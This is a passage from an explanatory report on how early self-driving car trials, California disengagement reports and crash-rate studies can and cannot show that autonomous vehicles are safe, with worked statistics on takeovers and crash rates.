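Breslow's reasoning is sound for the licence Google wanted. Every vehicle has conditions it cannot handle, and it is better for a company to declare them than to hide them. Nevada also required two people in the car. Urmson's takeover at the construction work can even count in Google's favour, because the car stopped and a trained driver took control, as should happen in supervised testing.

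It is less clear what would have counted as a failure, because Harris doesn't say how many takeovers would have kept Google from getting the licence. The Prius would have failed by the standard of DARPA's races or BMW's drive to Ingolstadt, where a single takeover meant failure.

A human driving test also covers only a few streets, in that day's weather. Examiners can accept this because people carry their skills over to new places. Someone who learned to drive in dry Las Vegas will usually slow down in their first rainstorm. Nobody had good grounds to assume the same of software, which may handle one kind of junction perfectly and have no way to deal with another. The pass was therefore evidence only about the kinds of road and weather in the test, and a cautious regulator could have licensed autonomous mode for those conditions alone.

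DMV officials instead drew a much broader conclusion in public, telling AP that the demonstrations showed the car was as safe as a human driver, or perhaps safer. Breslow said other drivers honked at it more often "because it's being safe". A 14-mile (22 km) drive is too short to support that comparison. A car that crashed once every 1,000 miles on average, 100 times as often as human drivers by Urmson's figure, would still complete the drive without a crash about 99 times in 100.

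Breslow, the head of the DMV, had also said that Nevada was proud to be the first state to embrace the technology, which was awkward for an examiner. The notes include criticism, so Breslow was not simply promoting the car, but an examiner from outside the department would have been more convincing.

The public heard almost immediately that the car had passed, but did not learn about the takeovers or Google's conditions for more than two years. Harris got the documents by sending eight or ten requests to various state agencies, which took between two and six weeks to reply. Google made little use of its Nevada licence. It did most of its testing in California, and after the licence expired in May 2013, it did not renew it for at least eight months.

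### Simulation instead of a test track

By July 2013 only California, Florida and Nevada had laws that allowed self-driving cars on public roads, according to Carsales' *Autonomous car passes city driving test* (2013). California's testing rules came into effect on 16 September 2014, and Google tried to influence those too. In 2014 Ron Medford, the safety director of Google's project, wrote to state officials proposing that they accept computer simulations in place of tests on private tracks or closed public roads when certifying the cars. Google also argued that California did not need reports of disengagements. Knight Science Journalism reported that, as of September 2014, the state had not changed its rules to suit Google.

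Medford argued that simulations were more valuable because manufacturers could test their software in far more conditions than on any track. A simulator can run the same left turn thousands of times, with small changes in the oncoming car's speed, and nobody gets hurt if the software makes a mistake.

But the company would also write the simulator, which would give it even more control over the conditions than it had in Las Vegas. Its engineers can include only situations they have recorded or imagined, and the simulated sensor data may be cleaner than what real sensors record in glare or dust. Simulation results would be more persuasive if the state chose the situations and kept some secret until the test.

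### How Braunschweig got its permit

In Germany, engineers at the Technical University of Braunschweig obtained permission to test in city traffic. Their Stadtpilot ("city pilot") project aimed to have a Volkswagen Passat estate called Leonie drive itself along the city's inner ring road. According to the paper *Stadtpilot*, by Nothdurft, Hecker and colleagues, there was no legal framework for such a car. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be a person, and says that "Every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle".

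The team therefore needed an exceptional permit. It wrote a safety concept with TÜV Nord, an inspection body that handles licences for experimental vehicles, and the state government of Lower Saxony approved it. Much of the concept dealt with whether a safety driver could correct the computer's mistakes in time.

First, the engineers limited how far, how fast and how hard the computer could turn the steering wheel. The maximum angle depended on the car's speed, because sideways acceleration at a given angle rises roughly with the square of speed. The same turn of the wheel produces about 16 times as much sideways acceleration at 60 km/h as at 15 km/h. To set the limits, the engineers measured how far people turned the wheel in ordinary city driving. They then checked at a test site, at different speeds, whether the driver could still control the car after a sudden steering command.

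Leonie could enter autonomous mode only when 12 conditions were met. For example, someone had to be in the driver's seat with the seat belt fastened, and the data recorder had to be working. The expected error in the satellite position and the car's distance from its planned path each had to be less than 40 cm. If any condition failed during a drive, autonomous mode ended immediately and the safety driver had full control. This works only with a very attentive driver, because a car at 60 km/h travels nearly 17 metres every second.

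The safety concept also required the team to test each software release on a closed site before using it in traffic. The engineers bundled every release so that nobody could alter part of it unnoticed. Harris describes no such requirement in Nevada, where a software update after 1 May could have made the Prius behave differently from the car the examiners had ridden in.

In its public demonstration on 8 October 2010, Leonie drove more than 40 km in four hours, at up to 60 km/h. It covered the same 2.5 km section of the 11 km ring road about 16 times, so the drive was a better test of consistency than of versatility. The car kept in lane, adjusted to the traffic and made a U-turn at a junction. Nothdurft and colleagues report no errors or dangerous situations.

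Leonie also responded to traffic lights but could not yet recognise their colour, so the co-driver looked at each light and entered its state on a touchscreen. Nothdurft and colleagues report this openly, but a spectator who saw the car stop at a red light would naturally have assumed that the computer had recognised it.

Nevada asked for a safety plan too, but its road test concentrated on how well the car drove. Braunschweig's tests also covered what would happen if the car suddenly drove badly, which probably matters more for other people on the road during a supervised trial.

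### Who sat in BRAiVE's driver's seat

Leonie's software would not have let the car drive itself with nobody in the driver's seat, but according to VisLab, BRAiVE drove itself with that seat empty in Parma on 12 July 2013.

On its website, VisLab described the drive as the first in history on such a mixed route in public traffic with "nobody on the driver seat". It said it left the seat empty to underline how robust the system was. In the conference paper *PROUD-Public road urban driverless test* (2014), Broggi, Cerri and colleagues also called it the first test on open urban roads "with nobody behind the steering wheel". But in their 2015 journal paper, Broggi and colleagues write that "a human operator was sitting in the driver position" for safety and could take control if necessary. The journal paper's eight authors include all seven from the conference paper, but they do not explain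 the difference.

By early August 2013, Templeton found it unclear how VisLab had done the test, because the press release emphasized the empty seat but the video showed a safety driver there at all times.

Several other sources repeat the claim that the seat was empty, but none seems to be independent evidence. Two are announcements from the University of Parma, *Il veicolo autonomo del VisLab conduce Piero Angela* (2013) and *Presentazione del nuovo veicolo a guida automatica DEEVA* (2014), and VisLab was part of the university. Angela Chiari, the city of Parma's mobility manager, makes the same claim in *Il futuro della mobilità sostenibile*, but her description closely follows the text on VisLab's website. Carsales repeated the claim in Australia, relying on VisLab's statements.

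The journal paper is stronger evidence, because VisLab had nothing to gain by contradicting its own claim to a world first. The video supports the paper but is not conclusive, since it may show a different run, or somebody may have sat in the seat for only part of the route. Italy's vehicle-licensing authority, the national traffic police, the road company ANAS, and the city and its police cooperated with VisLab. Any written conditions they set for the test might show whether someone had to be at the wheel, but VisLab's accounts do not give any.

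VisLab gives more detail about the other safeguards. A passenger had a brake pedal, and people in a car behind could shut BRAiVE down by radio. Neither safeguard let anyone steer, and an abrupt stop on the ring road could have caused a rear-end collision. The people in the following car would also have had to spot a mistake from outside before they could react.

Somebody on board had the job of intervening, so the trial was supervised whether or not anyone sat in the driver's seat, but the difference affects how to judge the result. If someone was at the wheel, the drive was an ordinary supervised test that needed no takeover. If the seat was empty, VisLab trusted the car to steer itself through traffic although nobody on board could correct it except by braking, which would have been more impressive and more dangerous.

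### Steve Mahan's three rides

A person in the driver's seat may not be able to take over. In 2012 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in the driver's seat of one of Google's Priuses. He could not have watched the road or taken over safely, but a trained test driver was also in the car, and police escorted it. The test driver later described this ride and two others in Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one*.

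Mahan's second ride, in 2014, took place in a closed car park with hardly any traffic, so it could show little about how the car would behave on a street.

In autumn 2015 Mahan rode through Austin, Texas, with no police escort and nobody else in the car. The test driver watched from the pavement. In everyday traffic, the car handled four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian with a pushchair, and it turned left without a green arrow to hold back oncoming vehicles. Waymo calls this the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. VisLab had claimed its own first two years earlier, but even if BRAiVE's driver's seat was empty, its passenger had a brake pedal and was responsible for using it, a responsibility Mahan did not have in Austin.

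The conditions still favoured the car, as the ride took place on a sunny morning. Waymo does not say how long the route was, how often its cars had driven it beforehand or whether staff could stop the car remotely. It does say that the car was prepared for people on unicycles or a vehicle coming the wrong way down a narrow street. This may well be true, but it describes the company's preparations and not a result of the ride.

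Google took a much greater risk in Austin than in Las Vegas, because no one in the car could correct its mistakes. The ride is therefore good evidence that Google was confident in that car on that route, but a single trip is weak evidence of how often the car would fail. Google kept test drivers on board for the fleet's next million miles, so it apparently did not think its cars were generally ready to drive without them.

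### A checklist for reading a trial

1. **Route:** Who chose the streets, and could the team practise on them? A route that an outsider picks on the day is stronger evidence.
2. **Map:** How much of the route had the team mapped in advance, and had anything changed since then?
3. **Weather and time of day:** What conditions did the car actually meet? A company's assurances about other conditions are not test results.
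4. **Permission:** Who approved the trial, what limits did they set, and did the approval cover the exact software in the car?
5. **Supervision:** Who could intervene, and could they steer or only brake? Include people outside the car, and anyone who gave the computer information during the drive.
6. **Passing:** What would have counted as a failure, and did anyone decide this before the drive?
7. **Records:** Who recorded the takeovers and unsuccessful attempts, and can outsiders see those records?

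## Counting the times a person took over

The public learned about the takeovers in Las Vegas only because Harris asked for the documents. California, by contrast, required every company with a testing permit to record certain takeovers from September 2014 and report them each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, along with the miles its cars had driven. Google's first report covers 424,331 miles. Outsiders can use it to calculate a takeover rate, but that rate depends heavily on which takeovers the company counted.

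### What the rule covered

Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted the rule in full. The rule defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode, either because the car detects a failure of its own technology or because safe operation requires the test driver to take control immediately. For each month, a company had to report how many disengagements it had, what kind of road they happened on and what caused them. It also had to report the miles each car drove in autonomous mode and how long drivers took to respond to a failure alert. The first report ran from the date of the permit to 30 November of the following year, so Google's covers the 15 months from September 2014 to November 2015.

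The word "requires" excludes most takeovers. Waymo (2016) explained in the next year's report that its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, and many thousands of times a year. It considered most of these switches routine. A driver might take over to give a smoother ride, to help traffic flow or because a nearby cyclist was behaving oddly. The computer also handed back control because of minor anomalies that needed no immediate response. The DMV meant to leave such events out, and Waymo quotes it as wanting to avoid reports of "each common or routine disengagement".

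It makes sense to exclude takeovers that weren't needed for safety, because counting every takeover against a company would give it an incentive to tell its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. But the company itself decides which takeovers were needed for safety, and nobody outside it can check the thousands it leaves out.

The rule also did not require companies to report how fast the car was going or how bad the outcome might have been. They did have to report causes, but an outsider can learn little from what they wrote. Of Waymo's 124 disengagements in the 2016 reporting year, no more than seven involved weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles or debris. The company put the largest group, 51, under the vague heading "software discrepancy".

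### Google's first report

Google reported 341 disengagements, or about one every 1,240 miles. Of the 69 driver takeovers, 13 are listed in the table as simulated contacts because the car touched something when Google replayed them in its simulator without the driver's action.

| Event | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| The car detected a failure and handed over control | 272 | about 1,560 |
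| A driver took over for safety | 69 | about 6,150 |
| Simulated contact | 13 | about 32,600 |

Waymo describes a system that detects failures by running thousands of checks on the car every second. It looks mainly for a lost connection between the main computer and its backup, odd readings from the sensors that track the car's position and acceleration, and irregularities in the steering or brakes. When it finds one of these problems, it alerts the driver with a distinct sound and a visual signal.

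Google's drivers took control an average of 0.84 seconds after the alert. In that time, a car travels about 9 metres at 25 mph and about 24 metres at 65 mph. Google's drivers were far quicker than those in the Virginia Tech study, as one would expect of trained people already watching the road.

The true reaction time was probably a little longer than the reported average. Waymo's list for 2016, when the average was 0.90 seconds, includes many responses of 0.1 seconds and one of 2.4. Nobody can hear a signal and react to it in a tenth of a second, so in those cases the driver was presumably already taking over. The average also covers only failures that the car detected. When the computer misjudged a situation and didn't detect the error, it gave no alert, so there was no reaction time to measure and the driver had to spot the mistake unaided.

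### Replaying a takeover

The simulated contacts were Google's attempt to estimate how often its cars would have hit something if nobody had taken over.

The simulator starts from the recorded sensor data and removes the driver's action. It predicts where the driving software would have taken the car and what nearby pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles would have done. Engineers can also vary everyone's timing, speed and angle to find out whether a harmless result was luck.

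They sort the takeovers by the results. Some turn out to have been unnecessary, as the one for the cyclist in Markoff's ride probably was. Harris writes in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo reported a driver's takeover only if the replay showed that the car would have done something unsafe. So the simulator helps determine the number of takeovers in the report as well as the number of contacts.

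In 56 of the 69 takeovers that Google reported, the car would probably have avoided contact without the driver's help, but these cases still revealed faults that could cause a collision elsewhere. Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, a repost of a Guardian article, quotes Google as saying that these faults included problems with perceiving traffic lights, problems with yielding to pedestrians and cyclists, and traffic violations. In the other 13 cases, Google believed that its car would have made contact and that a human driver could reasonably have avoided it.

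The hardest part of the replay is predicting how other people would have reacted if the computer had kept driving. The recording shows only how they reacted to the human driver after the takeover, so the simulator has to rely on assumptions.

Whether a simulated replay of a takeover ends in a collision can depend on how the other driver is assumed to react. In an invented example, Google's car starts to pull out in front of a van that is 35 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, and the safety driver brakes. In the replay the car keeps going and needs 2.5 seconds to clear the van's lane. If the simulated van holds its speed, it hits the car after 2.3 seconds. If the van's driver instead reacts after one second and brakes moderately, at 4 metres per second squared, the van has travelled 33 metres when the car clears the lane, and they miss each other by two metres.

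Neither assumption is obviously wrong, since most drivers brake when someone pulls out but some are looking elsewhere. Waymo says that its engineers built the simulator themselves, and it doesn't explain in its report how the simulated road users react. The figure of 13 contacts is therefore Google's own estimate. A scrape against an obstacle and a collision with a cyclist each count as one contact, so the figure also doesn't measure harm.

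### Whether the cars improved

Google reported that its cars drove 785 miles per detected failure in the last months of 2014 and 5,318 in the last quarter of 2015. Urmson called it encouraging that "the numbers are going down", according to *Google Car's Computer Got Smarter In 2015*, a USA Today report reposted by Consumer Watchdog.

The first figure includes September 2014, which added miles but no detected failures. Counting only October to December lowers it to about 724 miles per failure and makes the improvement look slightly larger. More seriously, the figure for the last quarter of 2015 covers only October and November, because the report ended there, and two months can easily be unusually good or bad. In 2016, for example, Waymo's cars drove about 6,480 miles per reportable disengagement in April but only about 3,100 in July.

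Longer periods give a fairer comparison. Splitting the 15 months at the end of March 2015 produces these results:

| | September 2014 to March 2015 | April to November 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | about 112,600 | about 311,800 |
| Detected failures | 154 | 118 |
| Miles per detected failure | about 731 | about 2,642 |
| Driver takeovers for safety | 28 | 41 |
| Miles per driver takeover | about 4,020 | about 7,604 |

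The fall in detected failures is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. The engineers may have made the car more reliable, but they could also have reduced the count by raising the thresholds at which an irregularity triggered an alarm. Waymo says it set these thresholds conservatively but does not say whether they stayed the same.

The trend in driver takeovers is based on far fewer events. The cars drove about 27 per cent of their miles before April 2015, so if the takeover rate had stayed constant, about 18 of the 69 takeovers would have fallen in that period. The actual number was 28, and chance alone would produce that many or more only about one time in 100.

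That calculation makes the trend look more certain than it is. It assumes takeovers happen independently, but a single software fault can cause several before anyone fixes it. The result also depends partly on where one splits the period. And the count reflects people's judgement as well as the car's driving, because drivers decide when to step in and Google decides which of their takeovers to report.

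Waymo reported 0.13 driver takeovers per 1,000 miles for December 2015 to November 2016, down 19 per cent from 0.16 in the first report. With roughly 80 takeovers, a drop of that size could easily be chance. The rate for April to November 2015 was already 0.13, so there was no visible improvement after the spring of 2015. The cars may have improved early that year and then levelled off, or the rate in the first seven months of the first report may have been unusually high by chance.

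Urmson had told the Guardian that the team kept adding abilities and moving the cars into more challenging situations, so the figures could get worse for a time while the cars improved. This is plausible, but it also weakens the case for reading a fall in takeovers as progress, since the cars may have been driven on easier roads.

Waymo wrote in its report on 2016 that its objective in testing was "not to minimize disengagements", but to gather as much data as possible while driving safely. Yet when the DMV published the report, Waymo announced that its overall rate had fallen from 0.8 to 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles and called this a "four-fold improvement" in its technology. About 95 per cent of the fall came from detected failures, which dropped from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles, while the rate at which people had to correct the car's driving barely changed.

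Simulated contacts also fell. Harris gives nine for 2016, or one per 70,700 miles, although Waymo no longer includes the number in its report. The distance per contact was twice that of the year before, but this is weak evidence of a change because there were only 13 contacts in the earlier period and nine in the later one.

### The dispute over removing the driver

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited Google's first report as a reason to keep a driver in every car. In a press release, John Simpson, who ran the group's privacy project, asked how Google could propose a car with no steering wheel when its technology had "failed and handed control to the driver 272 times". In another 69 cases, a test driver had felt compelled to intervene. The group also called on Google to publish any video and technical data it had on the incidents.

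Urmson replied that the figures showed the value of a safety driver during testing, which Google had never doubted. But he said that ordinary American drivers were effectively untrained and that it was very hard for them to supervise a system that worked so well. Google had seen this when its employees stopped watching the road on their commutes.

Simpson's figures show that Google's cars, as of 2015, regularly relied on a person, but not that they would have crashed 341 times. Many of the detected failures may have been harmless, and 56 of the driver takeovers would probably have ended without contact. The 13 simulated contacts understate how often the cars relied on a person, because Google drew them only from the driver takeovers and gave no equivalent figure for the 272 detected failures.

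A driverless car that detects a failure has to bring itself to a safe stop. The total would be just the 13 contacts, or one per 32,600 miles, if Google's cars could have done this every time, and 285, or one per 1,490 miles, if they never could. The true total is somewhere between, and the report doesn't include enough information to narrow the range. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, raised a similar point with Harris about the 2016 report. He wanted to know whether Waymo's cars could have pulled over on their own when they detected a failure, instead of immediately handing control to the driver.

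In October 2021 a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) traces the shutdown to tiny rounding differences, which the car's self-check could wrongly flag as an error in its position. A safety driver as quick as Google's would probably have had time to take over.

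The rates also help to explain how Google could send Steve Mahan through Austin alone in the autumn of 2015. If the ride was 10 miles long, the chance of any reportable disengagement was about one in 200 at the Californian rates for April to November, so Google could reasonably expect it to go well. But a fleet driving 100,000 miles a month at the same rates would have had about 50 disengagements a month, so the car was not ready to replace its safety drivers.

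Urmson also told the Guardian that Google would not release figures from before 2014, because they were out of date. Those figures would reveal little about the cars of 2015, but they could have shown how many attempts the team had needed for its ten 100-mile routes.

### Why the 2016 reports do not give a ranking

Nine companies reported a total of 2,578 disengagements on Californian roads for 2016. Harris calculated that a self-driving car had "failed about every 3 hours", counting calendar hours rather than hours of driving. More than half of the disengagements came from three cars belonging to the parts supplier Bosch.

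| Company | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 0.2 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | about 330 |
| Bosch | 983 | over 1,400 | 1,467 |

On these figures Bosch's rate is more than 7,000 times Waymo's, but the companies counted takeovers differently, so the gap doesn't show that Bosch's cars were that much more dangerous. Waymo left out its routine takeovers, and Harris says it ran the rest through its simulator before deciding which to report. If 6,000 of those routine takeovers had happened in California and Waymo had included them, its rate would have been nearly 50 times higher without any change in how its cars drove.

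The companies also tested for different purposes. Only Waymo and Cruise, which was owned by General Motors, had large general-purpose testing programmes. Smith thought the low mileages and high disengagement counts at the other companies suggested that engineers occasionally took out a car to collect data for a particular project. Nearly all of Tesla's 182 disengagements happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly while the company was filming a promotional video. Tesla had reported none the year before, which could have meant either that its cars had driven without any disengagements or that it had not tested them on public roads in California.

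BMW drove less than 1,000 miles in California in 2016, so readers can learn almost nothing from its report there about the cars it was testing around Munich. Honda and Volkswagen held California permits but drove no autonomous miles in the state. Uber had taken its cars to Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require such reports.

A company's own figures over time are easier to interpret, as long as the way it counts takeovers and the roads it drives on stay roughly the same. Cruise's takeover rate fell from more than 500 per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to fewer than 3 in September 2016. But its cars drove less than 5 miles in that first month, so two or three takeovers would have been enough to produce the earlier rate.

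### What California requires in 2026

California required disengagement reports for more than a decade. When the state allowed driverless testing in 2018, it added a clause to the rule in the California Code of Regulations, because a driverless car has no driver to take over. The clause covered cases in which somebody had to switch off the technology for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

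The reports gradually covered a smaller share of the driving. Companies had to file them for testing, but not for public service under a deployment permit. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The State Assembly's paper puts Waymo's total in the state at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The DMV also warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

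On 28 April 2026 California abolished disengagement reports. The state DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included precautionary and routine interventions. The DMV had written the 2014 definition to exclude routine takeovers, but Bosch's count suggests that some companies reported them anyway.

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* replaces the old count with several new ones:

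- **System failures:** each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably, with the date, time, location and a plain-language cause.
- **Immobilisations:** each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it.
- **Hard braking:** each time a test car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.
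- **Mileage:** the miles each car drives in autonomous mode.

Companies report monthly instead of yearly. The failure reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect, around 26 August 2026 counting from the date in TÜV Rheinland's *USA*. Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law.

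Under the new rule, companies must report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they cannot omit one because a simulated replay showed no harm. But the definition of a failure may exclude some of the most informative takeovers. If every sensor and computer is working but the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait, the safety driver may have to brake. Under the 2014 rule this was a disengagement, because safe operation required the driver to act. A company could now argue that the software made a poor prediction but nothing malfunctioned. Under that interpretation, many of Google's 69 driver takeovers, including some of those that led to contact in simulation, could go unreported.

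The hard-braking count depends less on a company's judgement because it uses the same physical thresholds for every car, but a lower count does not always mean better driving. Braking hard for a child who runs into the road is good driving but raises the count, while failing to brake at all adds nothing to it. Companies must therefore also report what object, if any, the system identified as the reason for braking. The requirement applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many of the residential streets where a child is most likely to run out.

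## What miles and crashes can prove about safety

Crashes measure harm more directly than takeovers do, and a company has less freedom to decide which ones count. But crashes are much rarer, so even after a fleet had driven a million miles, there were only a few to study.

### What a drive without a failure rules out

Suppose a car fails at random, λ times per kilometre on average. The chance that it drives n kilometres without failing is e^(−λn), which shrinks as λ or n grows. Statisticians commonly rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean drive less than 5 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the highest rate that survives this test, called the 95 per cent upper limit, is about

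3 ÷ n.

BMW's car drove 65 km to Ingolstadt with no takeover. That rules out only rates worse than one takeover per 22 km, because a car that averaged one every 22 km would still complete one in 20 such drives without any. By the same reasoning, BRAiVE's 13 km through Parma rules out only rates worse than one per 4.3 km. Both cars may have been far better than this, but the drives were too short to show it.

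Neither car crashed, so the same limits apply to their crash rates. A limit of one crash per 22 km is far too high to show whether a car is as safe as human drivers, who crash about once per 160,000 km by Urmson's figure.

### Why a first success proves less

Even these weak limits assume that failures are independent and that conditions stay constant. If BRAiVE's cameras failed mainly in low sun, late-morning drives could miss the problem, however many there were, so a limit based on those drives would apply only to similar conditions. Failures can also cluster, because one shower or badly marked stretch of road may cause several.

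The formula also assumes that the team would have reported the drive even if it had failed. BMW's engineers reported the drive of 16 June 2011 because it was their first success, after an unknown number of attempts. A car that needed a takeover every 22 km on average would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing any one attempt without one, but a 40 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 10 attempts and a 64 per cent chance in 20.

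Suppose the team had already driven the route four times, with three takeovers each time. With the successful drive included, the full record would be 12 takeovers in 325 km. The best estimate of the takeover rate would be one per 27 km, and the upper limit would be one per 17 km, which is worse than the limit from the successful drive alone.

If the engineers had improved the car between attempts, the earlier failures would be weaker evidence about the final version, and the best evidence would be every drive after the first success. Rauch and colleagues write that the car later covered several thousand kilometres without driver intervention. If this means 3,000 km with no takeover, the limit improves to one takeover per 1,000 km. If it is only the sum of the stretches between takeovers, the formula does not apply.

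### The distance needed to measure deaths

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death before anyone could say with 95 per cent confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, gives the same distance. They write R for the chance of driving one mile without a failure and C for the confidence level, and calculate

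n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R).

For very rare failures, this is nearly the same as the simpler formula. They calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. At the pace of its record month, August 2016, Google's fleet would have taken about 180 years.

The distance depends on how much certainty people want. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. If anyone died, the fleet would need to drive farther to support the same claim, about 435 million miles after one death and about 580 million after two.

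Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would need to observe (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96, deaths to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars. Safer cars would take even longer, because deaths would be rarer.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (SAE International, 2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The paper proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. Its objection does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which was calculated without the normal distribution. Kalra and Paddock used the normal distribution where they expected more than 30 failures, and it works reasonably well for numbers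 that large.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they can be studied sooner. Kalra and Paddock give human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the formula, self-driving cars would have to travel about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to show that their rate is no higher than the human one. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, but they had been in 11 crashes.

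Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety". GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, lists the alternatives they suggested:

- **Accelerated testing**, which aims to gather evidence faster than ordinary driving can.
- **Virtual testing and simulators**, which Google had proposed to California in 2014.
- **Mathematical modelling** of how often the system would fail.
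- **Scenario testing**, in which the car faces chosen situations.
- **Pilot studies**, which put a limited number of cars into use.

All of these methods need some link to real traffic. Simulator results are little help in estimating the crash rate unless somebody knows how often each situation occurs on the road. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever the method, and wanted regulations that could change as evidence came in. In later testimony, RAND added that a road test like a human driving test could show basic skills but not safety. Nevada's test of Google's Prius had this limitation.

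### Three studies of a handful of crashes

Researchers therefore compared Google's crashes with those of human drivers. Three early studies used much of the same record and reached different results.

*A Preliminary Analysis of Real-World Crashes Involving Self-Driving Vehicles* (Schoettle and Sivak, 2015) covers 1,214,626 autonomous miles, 99 per cent of them Google's. Google's cars had been in 11 crashes, or 9.1 per million miles. In eight of these, another vehicle hit the car from behind. Four people had minor injuries, and none of the crashes was the self-driving car's fault.

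The American average was 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Google's rate looked nearly five times as high. But by official estimates, 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage and 24 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Schoettle and Sivak, both at the University of Michigan, adjusted for this, which raised the human rate to 4.1. Google's rate was still higher, but its 95 per cent confidence interval (4.5 to 16.3) overlapped with the human one (3.5 to 4.7), so Schoettle and Sivak concluded that they could not rule out a lower true rate for self-driving cars.

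Chance is a weaker explanation than that overlap suggests. At the adjusted human rate, a fleet would have had about five crashes over the same distance, and 11 or more only about one time in 75. A better explanation is that the two counts covered different kinds of crashes. California required companies to report every collision, however slight. Goodall (2021) points out in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* that the human figure included only crashes serious enough to meet the threshold for a police report. The adjustment added unreported crashes above that threshold but still left out the minor ones below it.

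Google commissioned the next study, *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, which Blanco, Atwood and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute published in January 2016. To account for minor collisions, they sorted Google's 11 crashes by severity. According to their slides, *Safety on City Streets*, two were at the most serious level, two more were serious enough for a police report, and seven were minor. The four more serious crashes amount to 3.2 per million miles, compared with a national estimate of 4.2 that included unreported crashes.

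That result depends heavily on how many crashes people fail to report. Goodall gives the study's range for the national crash rate as 2.75 to 9.87 per million miles. Google's rate is lower than most of that range but higher than the bottom of it. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) itself said there was too much uncertainty to conclude with strong confidence that Google's cars had fewer serious crashes.

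The study's other comparison used data that included unreported crashes. An American research programme called SHRP 2 had recorded about 34 million miles of driving with cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers. After correcting for the large share of young and old volunteers, the researchers calculated a human rate of 20.2 crashes of all three levels per million miles, more than twice Google's rate. Goodall calls this weak evidence because the study's interval for Google, 2.6 to 22.8, overlaps with the human one. The usual calculation for 11 crashes gives a narrower interval, about 4.3 to 15.5, entirely below the human rate. Google's cars, with their safety drivers, therefore probably did have fewer minor crashes per mile than human drivers.

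Teoh and Kidd published the third study, *Rage against the machine?*, in 2017. They worked at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Nearly all of Google's crashes had happened in Mountain View, so they compared Google's crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes there, counting only the Google crashes that met the threshold for a police report. According to Goodall's summary, Google had 2.19 crashes per million miles and drivers in Mountain View had 6.06, which makes Google's rate 64 per cent lower.

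Google's figure and its interval are consistent with only three crashes in about 1.4 million miles. A fleet driving that far at the Mountain View rate would have about eight crashes on average, and would have three or fewer only about one time in 30. Google's advantage was therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Teoh and Kidd did not add human drivers' unreported crashes, which made the comparison less favorable to Google.

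| | Schoettle and Sivak | Blanco and colleagues | Teoh and Kidd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | 1.21 million | 1.27 million | about 1.4 million |
| Crashes counted | 11, of any severity | 4 of 11 | about 3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.1 | 3.2 | 2.19 |
| Human baseline | 4.1, United States | 4.2, United States | 6.06, Mountain View |
| Unreported human crashes | Added an estimate | Added an estimate | Left out |
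| Result for Google | Higher rate | Lower rate, but uncertain | 64% lower rate |

Whether Google's cars look safer than human drivers depends on the baseline. The same 11 crashes make the cars look nearly five times as crash-prone as people when compared with the raw national figure, but less than half as crash-prone when compared with SHRP 2.

A later count is less favourable to Google. Harkey (2018), the president of IIHS, listed 19 incidents in autonomous mode up to the end of August 2016, nine of them possibly serious enough for a police report. Goodall's summary of Teoh and Kidd also includes a rate of 4.57 reportable crashes per million miles for Google, which fits nine crashes in about two million miles, compared with a police-reported human rate of 3.59. The intervals overlap widely, so these rates do not show that Google's cars were worse, but counting a few more crashes can easily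 reverse the ranking.

### What the averages and the question of fault leave out

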